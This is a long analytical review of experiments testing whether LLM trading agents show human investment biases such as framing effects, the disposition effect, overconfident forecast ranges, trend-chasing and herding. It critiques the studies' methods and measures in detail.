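Traders usually see how an asset has performed, not its odds in either form. Ge and colleagues tested this situation by replacing the stated odds with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn from the same gamble. For instance, a 70 percent chance of $100 might appear as fifteen payoffs of $100 and five of nothing.

Every leading model moved away from expected value when it saw histories instead of stated odds. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little, and Gemini 2.5 Pro somewhat more. The conversational models moved a long way, as did nearly all the smaller open models, including those trained to reason. Reasoning training alone therefore doesn't prevent a large shift. People, by contrast, came closer to expected value when they saw histories.

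Some change in choices is reasonable, because a history is only a sample. A payoff with a 10 percent chance will be missing from about one in eight 20-item histories, and an agent that has never seen it might sensibly give it less weight. But sampling can't explain why conversational models changed their choices so much more than leading reasoning models given the same histories. Many models also did better with 100 payoffs than with 20, so the lists weren't too long to process.

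This gap matters more for trading than the framing result does. Each of these histories came from one fixed gamble. Real price records are even harder to interpret, because past returns may come from conditions that no longer hold.

### The story around the numbers

Subject matter can change the effect's size and even its direction. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models a choice among three options with the same expected value: half a point for certain, a 50 percent chance of one point, or a 25 percent chance of two. He then used these numbers in different stories.

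Wording made almost no difference in the business merger scenario, the closest one to finance. The models chose the safe option 62 percent of the time when the company stood to gain market share and 66 percent when it stood to lose it, and they never chose the riskiest option. In the championship game scenario, they chose the safe option 89 percent of the time when the score was tied and the riskiest option 86 percent of the time when their team was behind. The pattern reversed in the career move scenario, where they chose the safe option 42 percent of the time with gains and 87 percent with losses.

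Payne reads this as evidence that models pick up attitudes to risk from the language of each field. But his stories change the facts as well as the wording. A team 15 points behind with two minutes left is in a different position from one that is level, so a coach who gambles only when behind isn't making a mistake. The career story likewise moves from an industry with growing opportunities to one with widespread layoffs. The results do show that a model's willingness to take risks in one setting is a poor predictor of its willingness in another, so a test built on sports or medicine may be of little use for predicting how an agent handles a portfolio.

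In these stories, the wording shifted the choices of two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4, about as much as those of the other models. In the military scenarios that Payne also tested, o3 usually worked out that the options had equal expected value, then chose on other grounds. When Payne replaced the stories with symbols, o3 and GPT-4o almost always answered that they were indifferent. When he made them choose, they took the certain option every time, for both gains and losses.

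### Irrelevant pictures

Irrelevant material can also change a model's choice. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (May 2026), Zheng had eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose repeatedly between a bond that always pays $3 and a stock that either pays $10 or loses $10. The stock is either "good", with a 75 percent chance of paying, or "bad", with a 25 percent chance. The model doesn't know which, but sees the stock's result after each of six rounds.

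Bayes' rule gives an exact answer here. The stock starts out equally likely to be good or bad, and each $10 payment triples the odds that it is good, while each loss cuts them to a third. After k payments in n rounds:

P(good) = 1 / (1 + 3^(n−2k))

If p is this probability, the stock's expected payoff is 10p − 5 dollars, which beats the bond's $3 only when p is above 0.8. Since p is 0.75 when payments outnumber losses by one and 0.9 when they outnumber losses by two, a model maximizing its expected payoff should buy the stock only when payments outnumber losses by at least two.

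Before each choice, Zheng showed the model a picture, such as a marriage proposal or a crying athlete, and asked what memories the picture brought to mind. Zheng also told the model that the picture had nothing to do with the investment. The models still chose the stock less than 40 percent of the time after the most unpleasant pictures and about 52 percent after the most pleasant. Zheng's headline figure for this gap, 16.8 percentage points, comes from a regression that controls for earlier results and choices. Zheng calculated it by taking the effect of moving up one tenth in the pictures' pleasantness ranking and multiplying by ten. Going from the bottom tenth to the top takes only nine steps, so the gap should be about 15 points.

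The models' stated probabilities averaged about 50 percent regardless of the picture and stayed close to the Bayesian answer. The models bought the stock far more often than those probabilities justified, even when Zheng removed the pictures or told them to base their decision only on their stated probability.

What the model wrote about the picture seems to affect its choice more than the picture does. Given the same picture, a model was more likely to buy the stock when its description of the memories was more cheerful. That description was still in the conversation when the model chose, much as a customer's small talk might stay in a trading agent's memory. Further training on invented restaurant reviews had a similar effect. A version of GPT-4o-mini trained on positive reviews chose the stock 51 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for one trained on negative reviews.

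The pictures add material instead of redescribing the payoffs, so this isn't a framing effect in the strict sense. The effect was weaker in the GPT-5.4 models but didn't disappear. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the picture, the stated probabilities shifted too. In the main experiment, the stated probabilities were nearly right but the choices were not, so someone who checked only the models' forecasts would have missed the problem.

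## Do they sell winners and hold losers?

In several experiments, LLM agents sold more readily after a price rose than after it fell. This looks like the disposition effect, but none of the experiments shows that the agents were reacting to the price they had paid. In the largest one, assets trading above their purchase price were usually also overpriced, which is a good reason to sell. The best-known finding of almost no effect comes from comparing two numbers that may be on different scales.

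### How Odean measured it

It isn't enough to count the winners and losers that an investor sells. In a rising market most holdings are winners, so someone who chose what to sell by drawing lots would mostly sell winners. Odean therefore compared sales with opportunities to sell. On each day that an investor sold something, he sorted all the investor's holdings into gains and losses relative to their average purchase price, and into those sold ("realized") and those kept ("paper"). He then calculated two proportions:

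PGR = realized gains / (realized gains + paper gains)

PLR = realized losses / (realized losses + paper losses)

The disposition effect is the proportion of gains realized (PGR) minus the proportion of losses realized (PLR). Suppose an agent sells on two days in a month. On the first day, it holds three winners and two losers and sells one winner. It then buys another stock, which falls. On the second day, it sells one winner and one loser.

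| | Gains sold | Gains kept | Losses sold | Losses kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Second day | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The agent realized two of five gains (40 percent) and one of five losses (20 percent). The difference is 20 percentage points and the ratio is 2. An unbiased agent would have a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1.

Odean studied 10,000 accounts from 1987 to 1993. Over the full year, these investors realized 14.8 percent of their gains and 9.8 percent of their losses, a difference of 5 points and a ratio of about 1.5. December was the only month when they realized a larger share of their losses (12.8 percent) than of their gains (10.8 percent).

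The difference depends on how many stocks an account holds. Someone with 20 winners and 20 losers who sells one stock at a time, always a winner, realizes 5 percent of gains and no losses. No seller could be more biased, yet the difference is 5 points, the same as for Odean's investors. Differences from two experiments therefore can't be compared directly if the portfolios were of different sizes.

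People's tendency to sell winners and hold losers also depends on how the rest of their portfolio is doing. *Corporate transparency and the disposition effect* (2026) reviews a 2024 study that found the effect for a given stock is large when the whole portfolio is down and much weaker when the portfolio is up. Most tests of language models use a single asset, so they can't detect this.

### Selling an overpriced asset

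The main evidence that LLM agents have the bias comes from *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, April 2026). Ouyang and Sui ran simulated markets with 14 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. In most markets, 20 copies of one model traded a single asset for 20 rounds, after three practice rounds. Others had 24 agents, half from one model and half from another.

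Each agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5 percent a round, and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability. The experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end. These terms kept the fundamental value at 14 throughout, and the prompt told the agents so. At that price, the average dividend of 0.7 is a 5 percent return, the same as on cash.

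Ouyang and Sui then used a regression to test whether a gain made an agent more likely to sell. They counted an agent as selling if it offered to sell more shares than it offered to buy, and as having a gain if the latest price was above its average purchase price. The table shows how much a gain added to the probability of selling.

| Fixed effects in the regression | Without forecasts | Controlling for forecasts |
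|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.050 | 0.016 |
| Agent, round and simulation | 0.039 | 0.033 |

A gain therefore made selling 1.6 to 5 percentage points more likely. All four estimates are statistically significant, though the smallest only just is. The largest matches Odean's 5 points only by coincidence. These agents had only one asset, so they never chose between a winner and a loser, and an order to sell counted as a sale even if nobody bought.

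The regression can record a rational sale as a disposition effect because of the purchase price it uses. The agents had not bought their first four shares, so Ouyang and Sui assigned those shares a purchase price of 14. An agent that has bought nothing since has a "gain" whenever the price is above 14, which is exactly when the asset is overpriced. At a price of 18, the average dividend is a return of only 3.9 percent, compared with 5 percent on cash, and the share will be worth 14 at the end, so a rational agent has good reason to sell.

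Later purchases only partly separate the two explanations. An agent that buys two more shares at 20 has an average purchase price of 16. If the price then falls to 15, the agent has a loss even though the asset is still overpriced. Cases like this could show which of the two matters, but the regression pools them with all the others. Its fixed effects control for what all markets share in a given round and for what stays constant within a market, but not for the price in a particular market and round.

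Controlling for forecasts gives a partial answer. If an agent sells because it expects the price to drop back to 14, its forecasts should show that drop. Adding them cut the estimate by about two-thirds in the simpler regression, but only by about 15 percent in the fuller one. Ouyang and Sui conclude that the purchase price influences selling independently of forecasts. But an agent can have a sound reason to sell that doesn't appear in its price forecasts. If it expects the price to stay at 18 for the next ten rounds, it will forecast no fall but still earn more by holding cash.

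The instructions make this explanation more likely. The prompt stated the fundamental value, 14, but not the agent's average purchase price, which the agent could only work out from recent trades and its own notes. After the practice rounds, the researchers asked each agent whether it had bought above the fundamental value or sold below it, and told it to write rules for itself. An agent that wrote "sell above 14" and followed the rule would look biased in the regression regardless of what it had paid.

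Ouyang and Sui also had DeepSeek score the agents' notes for signs of the disposition effect, and the scores were higher when the price was above 14. This measure has the same weakness, because their scoring instructions give half marks to the sentence "I will lock in my profits now", which an agent might just as well write when selling something overpriced.

They also say that all 14 models show the bias, but the estimates above pool the models. In some markets, such as DeepSeek V3's, the price hardly moved from 14, so there were few gains or losses to react to.

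A better analysis would compare agents in the same market and the same round, who face the same price and fundamental value but bought at different prices. Even then, the agents that paid more might have been more optimistic from the start. An experimenter could rule this out by assigning purchase prices at random, telling some agents that they had bought at 10 and others that they had bought at 18, and showing all of them the same price history and a current price of 14. If the first group sold more, the purchase price would have to be the reason.

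### A "near-zero" effect

Yee and Koh appear to have found the opposite. In their portfolio task, the models' disposition effect was 0.06 under the rational persona prompt, compared with a human benchmark of 1.60. The highest value under any persona was 0.21, which they describe as about 87 percent below the human level. They suggest that models lack the emotional attachment that makes people hold on to losing investments.

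The human and model figures may not measure the same thing. Yee and Koh's appendix defines the human figure as PGR divided by PLR, so an unbiased investor scores 1, and their calculation of statistical power also treats 1 as "no bias". They give no separate formula for the models' figure.

If 0.06 is also a ratio, the models realized losses about 17 times as readily as gains, which would be a very large bias in the opposite direction. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score of 0.00 would mean it never sold a winner. If 0.06 is a difference, which fits better with calling it near zero, it should be compared with Odean's human figure of 0.05. The models would then show about the same bias as people, and the 0.21 would be about four times the human level.

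Even that comparison depends on portfolio size. If a model had to sell one of two assets, one up and one down, a difference of 0.06 would mean that it sold the winner 53 percent of the time, which is barely a bias. So the effect may have been small, but the gap between 0.06 and 1.60 is not evidence of that. The measurement was also unstable. When Yee and Koh split their data in half, the halves did not consistently agree on how well the models matched people.

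They also wrote trick scenarios to check whether the models were reasoning or repeating a stereotype, and the four models passed 65 to 88 percent of those on the disposition effect. In one scenario, a model must sell either an asset that is down 15 percent or one that is up 15 percent, and selling the loser saves $0.45 a share in tax. The model passes if it sells the loser for that reason. Passing is some evidence that a model can put a stated benefit ahead of a tendency to sell winners.

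Two other published scenarios are less useful because the right answer in both is to sell the winner. In one, the winner's business is deteriorating, and in the other, its shares have risen so much that the portfolio needs rebalancing. An agent with a strong disposition effect could pass both by giving the expected reason. In the rebalancing scenario, Yee and Koh describe the bias backwards, as a reluctance to sell winners.

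### Past peaks as well as purchase prices

The largest gap between gains and losses comes from *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* by Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues (October 2025). They told a model that it had bought ten shares at 300 and asked it for one order. The current price was above 300 in half the situations and below 300 in the rest. They also varied whether the price was at a record or had moved back from one. They ran each situation 100 times.

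| Situation | GPT-4o sold | Qwen-2.5 7B sold |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, price at its highest ever | 97 | 86 |
| Gain, price down from a higher peak | 85 | 87 |
| Loss, price at its lowest ever | 10 | 7 |
| Loss, price up from a lower trough | 13 | 20 |

The model bought in all the other trials. A third model, Llama 3.1 8B, behaved similarly but sold more often at a loss (26 times at a record low and 35 times after a partial recovery).

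These gaps are far larger than any Odean found in people, but the study's design exaggerates them. The answer format required the model to buy or sell, so it could not keep its shares, which is what people with the disposition effect do with losers. The prompt also told the model to behave as an investor and to explain its emotion in detail, which invites it to imitate a human trader.

The effect of the purchase price again can't be isolated, because 300 was both what the model had paid and the starting price, and the prompt gave no fundamental value. A model that expected the price to return to its starting level would sell above 300 and buy below it even if it had paid some other amount. The prompt's instruction to keep a balanced portfolio doesn't explain the sales. The model held 30,000 in cash and shares that had cost 3,000, so balancing the two would have meant buying.

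Comparing records with reversals is more informative because the model's gain or loss came from the same range in both cases. GPT-4o sold less often when the price had come down from a higher peak. Hashimoto and colleagues interpret this as a second reference point. Someone who bought at 300, watched the price reach 400 and now sees 350 can count that as a gain of 50 or a loss of 50, and is less willing to sell if it feels like a loss. The peak did not affect Qwen's selling, but the trough did, with 20 sales instead of 7. GPT-4o's change from 10 to 13 could easily be chance.

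A simpler explanation for the peak result is that a past price of 400 suggests the share could get there again. This explanation involves a belief about the future and doesn't require a reference point. Whichever explanation is right, an experimenter has to keep the rest of the price history the same to isolate the effect of the purchase price.

Hashimoto and colleagues also put up to five Llama agents into a market with about a thousand simpler programs. In one run, the Llama agents bought and sold about equally often overall, but when the price was at a record high they sold 291 times and bought 102 times.

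### Why the studies disagree

All three studies included GPT-4o, so differences between models can't fully explain the conflicting results. The studies also differ in almost every other respect.

| Study | Measure | What the agent knows of its purchases | Instruction | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and Sui | Extra chance of selling after a gain | Recent trades and its own notes | Be rational and maximize profit | One asset, with a stated value of 14 and a price set by the agents |
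| Yee and Koh | Unclear, a ratio or a difference | A description of its holdings | Six personas, including a rational one | Invented assets whose prices ignore the agent's orders |
| Hashimoto and colleagues (single orders) | Selling rather than buying | Its gain or loss and its full trading history | Behave as an investor and explain your emotion | One asset with no stated value |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the use of different measures. A 5-point rise in the probability of selling, a score of 0.06 and a choice to sell in 97 of 100 trials might all come from the same tendency, but nobody has converted them to a common scale.

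Memory probably matters too. Hashimoto and colleagues put the gain or loss directly in the prompt, where the model was unlikely to miss it. In Ouyang and Sui's market, an agent in round 15 may have known what it paid in round 3 only if it had written the price down. A true purchase-price effect should be weaker there, which is another reason to suspect that their agents were reacting to the stated value of 14. The instructions may also help explain the difference, since one study encouraged calculation and the other encouraged acting like a person. These explanations are plausible but untested, because no study changed one of these features while holding the others fixed.

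Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, ran an older test that comes closer to a controlled comparison. They asked 20 models which of two holdings to sell, then swapped which one was the winner. They report evidence of all 30 biases they tested, including the tendency to sell winners and hold losers, in at least some of the models. However, the swap also switches the holdings' recent performance, so a model would give the same answers whether it based them on purchase prices or on a prediction that prices would reverse.

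### Live positions

Records from live trading don't yet settle the question. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on 6,400 positions that agents opened and closed on a cryptocurrency exchange in June and July 2026, mostly with simulated money at real prices. In 43.2 percent of cases, the price moved at least 3 percent in the agent's favor within 24 hours, but 49.3 percent of those positions still closed at a loss.

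These agents appear to have been too slow to take their gains, the opposite of selling winners early, though some of the favorable moves may have come after the agent had already closed its position. The median position in a sample from August was open for only about two hours, and an agent that sold at a small loss and then missed a rally would be counted in the 49.3 percent. Testing for a disposition effect would require counting everything else each agent held when it sold, as Odean did, and Barton and colleagues don't report that count.

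### A task in which winners are worth keeping

Psychologists usually avoid the overpricing problem with a task that Martin Weber and Colin Camerer published in 1998. *Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?* (Aamodt et al., 2025) describes a version with six assets that all start at $100. In each of 14 rounds, an asset either rises 6 percent or falls 5 percent. Its chance of rising is fixed at somewhere between 40 and 60 percent and is unknown to participants. The price has no fundamental value to return to, so a rise is a sign that the asset is one of the better ones.

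Suppose a rational investor thinks an asset is equally likely to have a 60 percent or a 40 percent chance of rising. Each rise multiplies the investor's odds that the chance is 60 percent by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and each fall divides them by 1.5.

| Record after seven rounds | Price | Chance it is the better kind | Expected change next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rises, 2 falls | $121 | 77% | +1.1% |
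| 2 rises, 5 falls | $87 | 23% | −0.1% |

Someone who bought both at $100 should keep the winner and sell the loser. An agent can't justify doing the reverse on the grounds that the winner was overpriced. But an agent that blindly chases rising prices would also keep its winners, so a good score wouldn't prove that it had worked out the odds.

Weber and Camerer found that people tended to sell winners and keep losers. The effect was much weaker when the experimenters automatically sold everyone's shares after each round and let people buy back what they wanted. If people had kept losers only because they misjudged which assets were good, they would have bought them back. Testing an agent the same way could show whether its mistake is in its forecasts or in how it handles shares it already owns.

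Nobody seems to have published a run of this task with language models as the traders. Aamodt and colleagues planned to use ChatGPT as an adviser to human investors, with 294 participants divided into groups that had no help, open access to ChatGPT, or access with prewritten prompts. Their registry entry, last updated in September 2025, contains no results. It does report that in an earlier experiment with the same task, which studied automated investment advisers, the average of PGR − PLR was slightly below zero. Researchers therefore can't assume that people show the bias in this task, and would need to test people and models on the same version of it.

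## Are they overconfident, and do they chase trends?

In experiments, models from 2024 and 2025 were overconfident and chased trends. Their forecast ranges were too narrow, and they expected recent price moves to continue even in data where such moves tended to reverse. Studies differ widely on how narrow the ranges were. The best AI forecasting systems of 2026 are much stronger than the models tested.

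### Three kinds of overconfidence

Economists use "overconfidence" for three different things: giving forecast ranges that are too narrow, overestimating one's skill at picking shares, and trading more than one's information justifies. These can go together, since an investor who trusts her forecasts too much has more reason to trade. But a language model agent might also trade too much just because its instructions tell it to look for a trade every morning.

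Narrow ranges are the easiest to test, because researchers only have to count how often the true value falls inside them. Researchers can detect excess trading in order records, such as those from live contests.

GPT-4o may overrate its skill at forecasting stocks. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked it to rank ten stocks by their return in the coming week and to state its confidence as a probability, which averaged 0.73. Taken literally, that is a 73 percent chance of getting all ten in the right order, which a random guess would do about once in 3.6 million tries. The probability may have been meant more loosely, but adjusting the forecasts for it didn't make them more accurate.

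### Counting the misses

Suppose an agent gives a range for next month's return on each of 100 shares and is 90 percent sure of each range. If its confidence is right, about 90 ranges will contain the actual return. If only 70 do, the agent has been wrong 30 times instead of about 10.

Luck can't explain a result that poor if the 100 outcomes are independent, because a well-calibrated forecaster would score between 84 and 96 about 19 times in 20. But shares tend to move together, and a crash that month could push most of them out of their ranges at once. A good test therefore covers many different months. It also counts misses above and below the ranges separately. An even split of 15 and 15 means the ranges are too narrow, but if all 30 returns land above, the ranges may be the right width and centered too low.

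Yee and Koh asked models for ranges that should contain the true answer 80 percent of the time, so a calibrated model would score 0.80. They report a score of 0.47 under the rational persona prompt, compared with 0.65 for people. They call this the exception to their finding that models start out less biased than people. But their results also show more anchoring, or sticking too close to an arbitrary starting number, in models (0.61) than in people (0.43), which is a second exception.

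The average across the four models is also lower than 0.47, at about 0.44. GPT-4o did worst, at 0.32. A persona prompt describing an overconfident investor only lowered that to 0.31, so the "rational" GPT-4o was already about as overconfident as the one given that persona.

Yee and Koh's trick questions on overconfidence are less convincing. In one, a company's quarterly earnings in millions of dollars are 2.1, 5.7, 1.3, 8.2, 2.8, 6.1, 3.4 and 7.5, and the model passes if its range for the next quarter is at least $5 million wide. But the earnings alternate between low and high, so the next quarter should be low. A model that noticed this could sensibly answer $1 million to $4 million, and it would fail.

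### GPT-4o's ranges for real stocks

Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to ten years of monthly returns on an unnamed stock. They asked for the return it expected next month, a low value that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high value that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. In 485 usable forecasts, the actual return fell between the low and high values 69.3 percent of the time. It would have fallen between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the same past returns 78.0 percent of the time.

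Returns beat GPT-4o's high value 19.3 percent of the time and fell below its low value 11.4 percent of the time, when each should have happened 10 percent of the time. Individual stocks occasionally make very large gains, and GPT-4o allowed too little for them. Yet it was too optimistic about the average month, expecting a return of 2.0 percent when the past returns in its prompt averaged 1.38 percent. Compounded over a year, that is the difference between about 27 percent and 18 percent. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step, use a statistical model or avoid human biases didn't remove the optimism.

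The table compares these results, and its last column estimates how wide the ranges were relative to correct ones, assuming that forecast errors follow a bell curve and that the ranges have the right center. An 80 percent range should then extend 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the center. A range that holds only 47 percent of outcomes extends 0.63, so it is about half as wide as it should be.

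| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 80% range | Estimated width (1 = correct) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Yee and Koh) | 32% | 0.32 |
| US finance chiefs, on the whole market | 36% | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Pro (Yee and Koh) | 47% | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini (Yee and Koh) | 49% | 0.51 |
| People (Yee and Koh's benchmark) | 65% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o (Chen and colleagues) | 69% | 0.80 |
| Percentiles of past returns | 78% | 0.96 |

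Whether models are more overconfident than people depends on the people they are compared with. The finance chiefs in a 2013 survey study, which Chen and colleagues use for comparison, were more overconfident than every model except GPT-4o in Yee and Koh's test.

The two GPT-4o results are harder to reconcile. Chen and colleagues' task was probably easier because it supplied ten years of data and spelled out the 1-in-10 chances in the question, but nobody has tested that explanation. Their own figure also changed between versions of the paper. The first version (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2024) reported 76.9 percent from 10,000 forecasts, close to the 79.0 percent for past percentiles. The later sample of stocks wasn't much harder, since the score for past percentiles fell by only a point. OpenAI may have changed the model in between. A single coverage figure is therefore weak evidence of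 how a model will do on another forecasting task.

### When is following a trend a mistake?

The right amount of extrapolation depends on how persistent returns are. Yee and Koh's formula puts a weight, θ, on the latest return, and the best value for θ is the correlation between one month's return and the next.

The share in the earlier example gains 1 percent in an average month and has just gained 10 percent. If the correlation between one month's return and the next is 0.3, the right forecast for next month is 3.7 percent, and an investor who forecasts this is reading a trending market correctly. If the correlation is −0.1, the right forecast is 0.1 percent, below the 1 percent that would be right if returns were unrelated.

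Whether chasing trends makes or loses money can also depend on the time span. US stocks have tended to reverse slightly over a week or a month, while past winners have tended to keep winning over several months.

Yee and Koh's models extrapolated from past returns, although the researchers had generated prices so that one month's return didn't help predict the next. The right θ was therefore about zero, but under the rational prompt the models' θ was between 0.43 and 0.54, enough to raise the 1 percent forecast above to about 5 or 6 percent. Yee and Koh describe this as milder than the human figure of 0.60, but the two numbers aren't comparable because their appendix defines the human figure as a correlation between forecasts and past returns. Someone whose forecasts moved by a hundredth of every change in returns could have a θ of 0.01 and a correlation of 1.

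### Trends in real returns

Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o's forecasts with actual stock returns. They had it rank the stocks in 1,283 past contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by expected return over the next week. GPT-4o received 12 weeks of returns without company names. It gave the latest week more than ten times the weight of the week before, compared with about three times for the human contestants. Returns tended to reverse, so the part of GPT-4o's ranking that came from past returns was negatively related to the returns that followed.

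The human contestants knew the companies and could read the news, while GPT-4o had only the returns, so it is unfair to conclude that the model chases trends three times as hard as people do. But GPT-4o could have used the same returns to bet on a reversal. Finance journals have documented short-term reversals since 1990, and GPT-4o can summarize that research when asked. When Chen and colleagues added market data and company accounts to the prompt, the model still put a heavy weight on the latest week.

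The most telling experiment used simulated market returns. The researchers varied the correlation between one month and the next from −0.9 to 0.9, showed GPT-4o 12 months of returns and asked whether the market would go up or down over the next six months. If the latest month was 5 points above average, a correlation of 0.9 implies about 21 extra points over the following six months. At −0.9, the gains and losses nearly cancel, leaving the total about 1 point lower than usual. GPT-4o barely adjusted for this difference. The weight it put on the latest month was 6.6 at a correlation of 0.9 and 5.9 at −0.9.

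Models can recognize a reversal when the prompt points it out. One of Yee and Koh's trick questions lists returns that alternate between gains and losses and describes the pattern in words. Their four models passed 72 to 81 percent of the questions on extrapolation. Detecting a reversal without such a description seems harder, though this may depend on the model. Bini and colleagues found that larger models' forecasts matched the true persistence of a series better than those of smaller models, which included GPT-4o in their classification.

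On actual S&P 500 returns, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-preview (an early OpenAI reasoning model) extrapolated about as much as GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues' best prompt summarized research on investors' tendency to extrapolate and told GPT-4o to consider whether the trend might reverse. It reduced the weight GPT-4o put on the latest month by about 30 percent, while a general warning about human biases had little effect.

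### Trends that the agents make themselves

Ouyang and Sui measured extrapolation in their simulated markets, where the agents' own orders set the price. Each round, the agents forecast the price for that round and for two, five and ten rounds later. The table shows how much a forecast rose for each extra percentage point of past return, with all controls included.

| Past return | This round | 2 rounds later | 5 rounds later | 10 rounds later |
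|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0.121 | 0.347 | 0.468 | 0.438 |
| One round earlier | 0.212 | 0.413 | 0.488 | 0.380 |
| Two rounds earlier | 0.182 | 0.297 | 0.313 | 0.120 |
| Three rounds earlier | 0.103 | 0.159 | 0.128 | −0.081 |

Ouyang and Sui emphasize the fall from 0.212 to 0.103 in the first column and interpret it as fading memory. But the latest return has a weight of only 0.121 there, less than either of the two before it. The weights rise and then fall as the returns get older, whereas GPT-4o strongly favored the latest week in the Forcerank contests.

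They also argue that the agents turn short trends into long ones, because the weight on the latest return grows from 0.121 in forecasts for the current round to 0.608 in forecasts for ten rounds later (0.438 with all the controls). Some growth is inevitable, since the longer forecast covers the total change over all those rounds. An agent that expected a trend to continue at full speed would have raised its ten-round forecast about ten times as much as its one-round forecast. The weight grew only about fivefold, or less than fourfold with all the controls, so these agents expected the trend to continue for a while and then fade.

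Extrapolating may have been reasonable over a round or two. Prices in these markets typically rose above the fundamental value of 14 and then came back, and the agents earned a bonus for predicting the price, whatever the asset was worth. If everyone else is buying, the best forecast for the next round may well be a higher price. Forecasting a higher price ten rounds later is harder to defend. The regression doesn't compare the forecasts with later prices, so we can't tell from it how much of the extrapolation was excessive.

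The forecasts did affect trading. Agents that predicted higher prices were more likely to be net buyers in the next round. Ouyang and Sui consider this link closer than the one found in people, but the comparison isn't direct, because their regression predicts whether an agent buys, while the human research they cite measures how much of their portfolios people hold in shares.

### Newer forecasting systems

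GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and AI forecasting has improved a great deal since. In spring 2026 Metaculus, which runs forecasting tournaments, compared a team of ten AI bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on 99 questions about real events, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals won by 1.25 points a question, a gap that could be chance, compared with 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025.

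The bots were ahead by 3.47 points on the 21 questions that asked for a number. Forecasters answer these questions with a probability distribution and lose points if it is too narrow. Bots that were badly overconfident should therefore have done poorly, though 21 questions are too few to be sure.

These results reflect whole systems, not just the language models in them. According to its maker, the winning bot gathered news from several services and combined repeated forecasts. Metaculus built its own bots by giving models a standard prompt and research tools, and none of them reached the top ten. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot.

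In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, drew a similar conclusion from its own benchmark. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record. Good Judgment, which sells their predictions and so has a stake in the answer, objected in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark compares current AI with human forecasts from July 2024. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus comparison, in which both teams answered the same questions in the same season.

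Doing well on such questions doesn't guarantee good forecasts of returns. Research helps a forecaster estimate Tesla's deliveries because much of the relevant information is already public. But next week's return on Tesla shares depends mostly on news that hasn't arrived, so a good forecast has to be a wide range centered near the long-run average.

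## Do they follow the crowd?

In trading experiments, LLM agents copy other traders less often than people do, largely because they give little weight to what others have done. Outside finance, many models copy heavily when they can see what is popular. Agents that ignore one another can still make the same trades at the same time, because they read the same news and run on similar models. This may matter more in markets than copying does.

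### When copying makes sense

Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $0 or $100, and anyone can buy or sell one at $50. Traders act one at a time. Each has a private tip that is right 70 percent of the time. They can see earlier trades but not the tips behind them.

1. The first trader's tip is good. She thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the share is worth $100, so she buys.
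2. The second trader's tip is also good, and he can infer the first tip from the first purchase. By Bayes' rule, two good tips make the chance 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84 percent, so he buys too.
3. The third trader's tip is bad. It cancels one of the two good tips she can infer, which leaves her at 70 percent. She buys against her own tip, and she is right to.
4. The fourth trader sees three purchases but learns nothing from the third, because that trader would have bought with either tip. He is in the same position as she was, and he buys as well.

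Economists call this an information cascade. From the third trader on, everyone copies the first two, so later trades reveal no new information. The cascade can also start from a mistake. If the share is worthless, there is a 9 percent chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two traders both get favorable tips, in which case everyone after them buys it too.

A moving price usually prevents traders from copying one another. If the price rises to $84 after two purchases, the third trader, who values the share at $70, sells. Copying is profitable only when the price lags behind what traders can infer from one another's trades.

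### Traders with private tips

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2026), both of the Federal Reserve, tested language models in a market of this kind. They released the first version of the paper in September 2025. Their experiment copies one that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London and published in 2009.

In the first version, every trader has a tip, and the dealer who sets the price knows that they all do. In the second, the dealer thinks there is only a 15 percent chance that anyone has a tip, so the price barely reacts to trades. Traders who have tips know that this estimate is too low. The table follows from Hansen and Lee's formulas, assuming earlier traders acted on their tips.

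| Purchases minus sales so far | Price, version 1 | Value given a bad tip, version 1 | Price, version 2 | Value given a bad tip, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 54 | 49 |
| 2 | 84 | 70 | 58 | 69 |
| 3 | 93 | 84 | 62 | 83 |

In version 1, the value is always below the price, so a trader with a bad tip should sell. In version 2, the value rises above the price after two net purchases, and from then on she should buy with the crowd.

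Hansen and Lee ran the experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, and averaged the results. In each of eight rounds, every agent stated what it would do with a good tip and with a bad one, which shows directly whether it was ignoring its tip.

| Decision | People, version 1 | Agents, version 1 | People, version 2 | Agents, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
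| Follows the tip, good or bad | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Follows one tip, doesn't trade on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Trades with the crowd whatever the tip | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Trades against the crowd whatever the tip | 9% | 9% | 2% | 0% |

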